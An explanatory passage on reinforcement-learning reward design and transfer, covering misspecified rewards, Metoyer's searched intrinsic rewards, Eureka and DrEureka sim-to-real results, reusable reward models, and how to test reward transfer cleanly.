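A reward can fail even when only the layout of the world changes. In Booth and colleagues' experiment with 30 people, 25 submitted a reward whose optimal policy was correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 of these rewards were also correct when the two were in opposite corners. For example, one reward gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 per step for being neither. When food was far away, the optimal policy under this reward was to stay hungry but not thirsty rather than go to eat.

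Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a machine-designed reward on a new task. The preprint describes a reward based on four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and operating a door or box. The level of each need, h, starts at 0.5 and changes at every step:

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + g − s·eₜ, kept between 0 and 1

V(h) = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

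rₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁)

Here g is how fast a need grows, s is how much an event reduces it, and e is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. With positive weights w, the agent earns reward when its needs fall, in addition to the ordinary task reward. The search sets w, g and s for each need, 12 numbers in all.

Metoyer ran two searches with 120 candidates each. One sampled the numbers at random, and the other used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on combinations of numbers that have done well. Both selected rewards on two grid-world tasks, DoorKey-8×8 and UnlockPickup. Metoyer then trained new PPO agents with the two winning rewards on these tasks and on KeyCorridor, a task that neither search had used. The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, so it favours fast learning:

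| Reward | DoorKey-8×8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Human-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The CMA-ES reward did transfer, since agents learned far more on KeyCorridor with it than with the task reward alone. But only 4 of the 20 agents trained with it learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 trained with the human-designed reward.

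The human-designed reward had an advantage on this task because Metoyer had adapted it to respond only to picking up a key and opening the door that starts locked. The CMA-ES reward gives a single bonus for operating any door or box, and KeyCorridor has several doors, so an agent may use up this bonus before it reaches the locked door. Metoyer did not test this explanation. On UnlockPickup, the human-designed reward responded to more general events and did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

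Results on the original tasks did not predict which search's reward would transfer better. When Metoyer retrained the finalists to choose each search's winner, the random-search reward scored slightly higher than the CMA-ES reward (0.632 against 0.596), but it did considerably worse on KeyCorridor. Scores from the search itself were even less reliable, as all three CMA-ES finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower when Metoyer retrained agents with new random seeds.

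Metoyer also kept the task the same but gave the agent a new action. In DoorKey-8×8, this action set all four needs to zero without penalty. For the CMA-ES reward, V starts at 0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64, which is also the most reward the needs can provide in one attempt. An agent that uses the action on its first step collects all of it. Picking up the key or opening the door then earns nothing extra, so the reward no longer guides the agent towards the goal. The average success rate during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. A reward can therefore still work after a change of actions, as Zheng and colleagues found, but fail if a new action directly changes the variables in the reward.

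Rewards that encourage general exploration may transfer more widely because they don't depend on the objects in one task. Metoyer reports that in 2020 Alet and colleagues searched for programs that compute curiosity rewards, and that two of the programs matched or beat published curiosity methods in very different domains. Reusing such a program is a form of reward transfer, but it transfers a way of exploring rather than a description of the task.

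Eureka's pen-spinning result combines reward transfer with policy transfer. The agent first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then kept both its policy and its reward while learning the spin. A reward for matching a target orientation can work for any list of targets, but the agent had already learned to handle the pen. Showing that the reward is enough by itself would require an agent with a random initial policy to learn the spin using that reward.

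The MuJoCo humanoid ran faster with Eureka's reward than with the official one. This shows only that the method transfers, because Eureka ran a new search in MuJoCo and selected a reward for agents trained there. Ma and colleagues had kept the simulator's internals out of the prompt so that the same prompt should work with other simulators. Testing whether a reward transfers would mean taking Eureka's reward for the Isaac Gym humanoid, matching its variables to those in MuJoCo, and training a new agent with it.

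Method transfer is useful, but it doesn't reduce the work required for the next search. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* notes that many systems still write and test rewards from scratch for every new task. It suggests that rewards would be easier to reuse if they described relations between types of object instead of naming one environment's variables.

### From simulation to a real robot

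No simulator exactly matches a real robot's motors, friction and weight. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended Eureka to deal with this difference. It trains policies entirely in simulation and runs them on a real robot without further training, so its main result is policy transfer. In the main experiment, a four-legged Unitree Go1 had to run forward at 2 metres per second.

DrEureka starts with a Eureka search that includes safety instructions in the prompt. An ordinary search may select a reward that produces fast but unnatural movement, or one that overworks the motors, because these can raise the score in simulation. The instructions for the Go1 ask for a level torso at a height of about 0.34 metres, smooth leg movements, and joints that stay within their limits. The reward that GPT-4 wrote multiplies five scores:

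R = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|z − 0.34|) × exp(−5u) × J × exp(−0.1a)

where v is the speed, z is the torso's height, u measures its tilt, and a is the size of the change in motor commands. J is 1 if all joints are within their limits and 0 otherwise. Without the safety instructions, the final reward was

R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25a − 0.25ω

where ω is the speed at which the torso rotates. If the robot runs at the right speed but its torso sinks to 0.20 metres, the first reward falls by half. The second does not change, because it ignores height.

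Next, DrEureka measures how much the simulated physics can change before the trained policy fails. It varies one quantity at a time, such as friction or gravity, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds. Ma and colleagues call these ranges a reward-aware physics prior, because they depend on the behaviour the reward produced. For gravity, DrEureka tried adding between −10 and 10 to each component and kept a range of −1 to 1.

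GPT-4 then uses these ranges to design the domain randomization, proposing 16 sets of narrower ranges with reasons for each. In one set, it narrowed the range for gravity to between −0.2 and 0.2 to represent slight slopes. DrEureka trains new policies for each set, with the physics varying randomly within the chosen ranges. This step transfers the reward to new learners and different physics, since the search that produced it used no randomization.

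Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a 5-metre track. They also tested several variations of the method, which make it possible to look at the reward and the randomization separately:

| Reward | Randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Human | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, average | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | DrEureka, best | 1.83 | 5.00 |
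| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Eureka, no safety instructions | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ma and colleagues report that DrEureka's policies ran 34% faster and 20% further than those from the human configuration across several surfaces, including artificial grass and a pavement. On the track alone, DrEureka's best configuration was 39% faster and its average one 26% faster, as calculated from the reported figures. The average is the fairer comparison because Ma and colleagues could identify the best configuration only by trying all 16 on the real robot.

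### How much the reward contributes

The headline comparison changes both the reward and the randomization. The first two rows of the table differ only in the reward, since both use the human randomization. Speed rises by only 0.03 metres per second, far less than the variation between trials. Distance rises from 4.17 to 4.83 metres, but this is also uncertain because the human configuration's distances had a standard deviation of 1.57 metres.

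The second and third rows both use DrEureka's reward but differ in randomization. Between them, the average speed rises by 0.31 metres per second, about nine-tenths of the total increase over the human configuration. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the randomization. However, Ma and colleagues did not train policies with the human reward and DrEureka's randomization, so it is unclear whether speed would have risen as much with the human reward.

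The policy trained with the human reward also had a harder task, because it learned to run at a range of speeds, with the target gradually raised, while DrEureka's learned to run only at 2 metres per second. In simulation, with the human randomization used for both, policies learned faster and performed better at the end of training with DrEureka's reward. Policies trained with the human reward made little progress without the schedule of rising speeds. DrEureka's reward is therefore easier to learn from in simulation, but it made the real robot hardly any faster.

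The safety instructions had a much clearer effect. Ma and colleagues compared rewards with and without them, using no randomization in either case:

| Safety instructions | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 1.70 | 1.21 |

The reward designed without the instructions made the simulated robot move quickly but drag three of its feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. A search that uses only simulated speed as F would choose the reward that fails on the real robot. This experiment compares two machine-designed rewards, so it shows the value of the instructions, not an advantage over the human reward.

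However, the reward alone does not guarantee a usable policy. When GPT-4 chose the randomization without the physics prior, policies trained with the same reward averaged 0.09 metres per second. Fifteen of the 16 policies made the robot move so jerkily that Ma and colleagues counted their speed and distance as zero.

In a second experiment, a robot hand had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. It turned the cube 3.24 radians, about half a turn, with the human configuration and 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, with DrEureka's best configuration. That is nearly three times as much rotation, or 190% more, though Ma and colleagues describe it in their introduction as nearly 300% more. On average, DrEureka's configurations turned the cube 4.67 radians and held it for 16.3 seconds before dropping it, while the human configuration never dropped it. Ma and colleagues report no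 separate tests of the reward and the randomization for this task.

DrEureka was also used to train the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing human configuration. Here the method was transferred to a new task, and the resulting policy was then transferred to the real robot. The simulator treated the ball as rigid, although the real one was soft and bouncy. The robot still stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory, where a person held it loosely by a horizontal strap, and for more than four minutes outdoors.

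### Reusable reward models

Some newer systems are designed for reward transfer and train one reward model for many tasks. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes several from 2025 and 2026. ReWiND (2025) learns a reward model from a small number of demonstrations, then uses it to adapt policies to new tasks described in words, without new demonstrations. RoboReward trains vision-language reward models on a large amount of data from real robots. Its training data also include artificially constructed failures, so that the models learn to recognise failure.

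Dopamine-Reward (2026) uses several camera views to estimate how far a robot has progressed through a task. Like potential-based shaping, it adds this estimate to the reward without changing the optimal policy. This is useful for transfer because a poor estimate on a new task may slow learning but does not change the goal.

These systems learn their rewards from recorded data, whereas Eureka and DrEureka select reward code by training agents on each candidate. Results from the learned-reward systems therefore don't show whether Eureka's rewards transfer, but these systems offer another way to avoid a new search for every task.

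### What a clean test of reward transfer would hold fixed

A clean test would freeze the reward and change only one of the learner, the task or the simulator. New agents would start from random policies, so that no earlier skill carries over, and get the same amount of training on each reward. The fitness function would stay the same, or measure the same kind of success if the task changes. Researchers would choose the new setting in advance and keep its results out of the reward search.

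At least four rewards would be needed for comparison: the old machine-designed reward, the expert reward from the original setting, the sparse reward, and a machine-designed reward from a new search in the new setting. The share of the possible improvement that survives is then

(F_old − F_sparse) / (F_new − F_sparse)

where F_old and F_new are the scores with the old and new machine-designed rewards. If the sparse reward scores 0.2, the old reward 0.5 and the new one 0.8, half of the improvement has survived. Calculating the same share for the expert reward would show whether human-written rewards transfer better.

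The test would also need several rewards from independent searches. As *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* points out, training ten agents on one generated reward measures how much training varies, but not how much the generated rewards vary.

Metoyer's KeyCorridor experiment meets many of these conditions. Metoyer publicly registered the tests before the search began, froze the reward, kept the learner the same and trained new agents. But Metoyer tested only one reward from each search and did not run a new search on KeyCorridor. The human-designed reward was not frozen from the original setting, since its events were adapted to the new task.

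For a real robot, the test would involve training policies with both the human-written and the machine-designed reward under each set of physics ranges. It would also require a separate physics prior for each reward, because ranges that suit a policy trained with one reward may be too wide or too narrow for a policy trained with the other.
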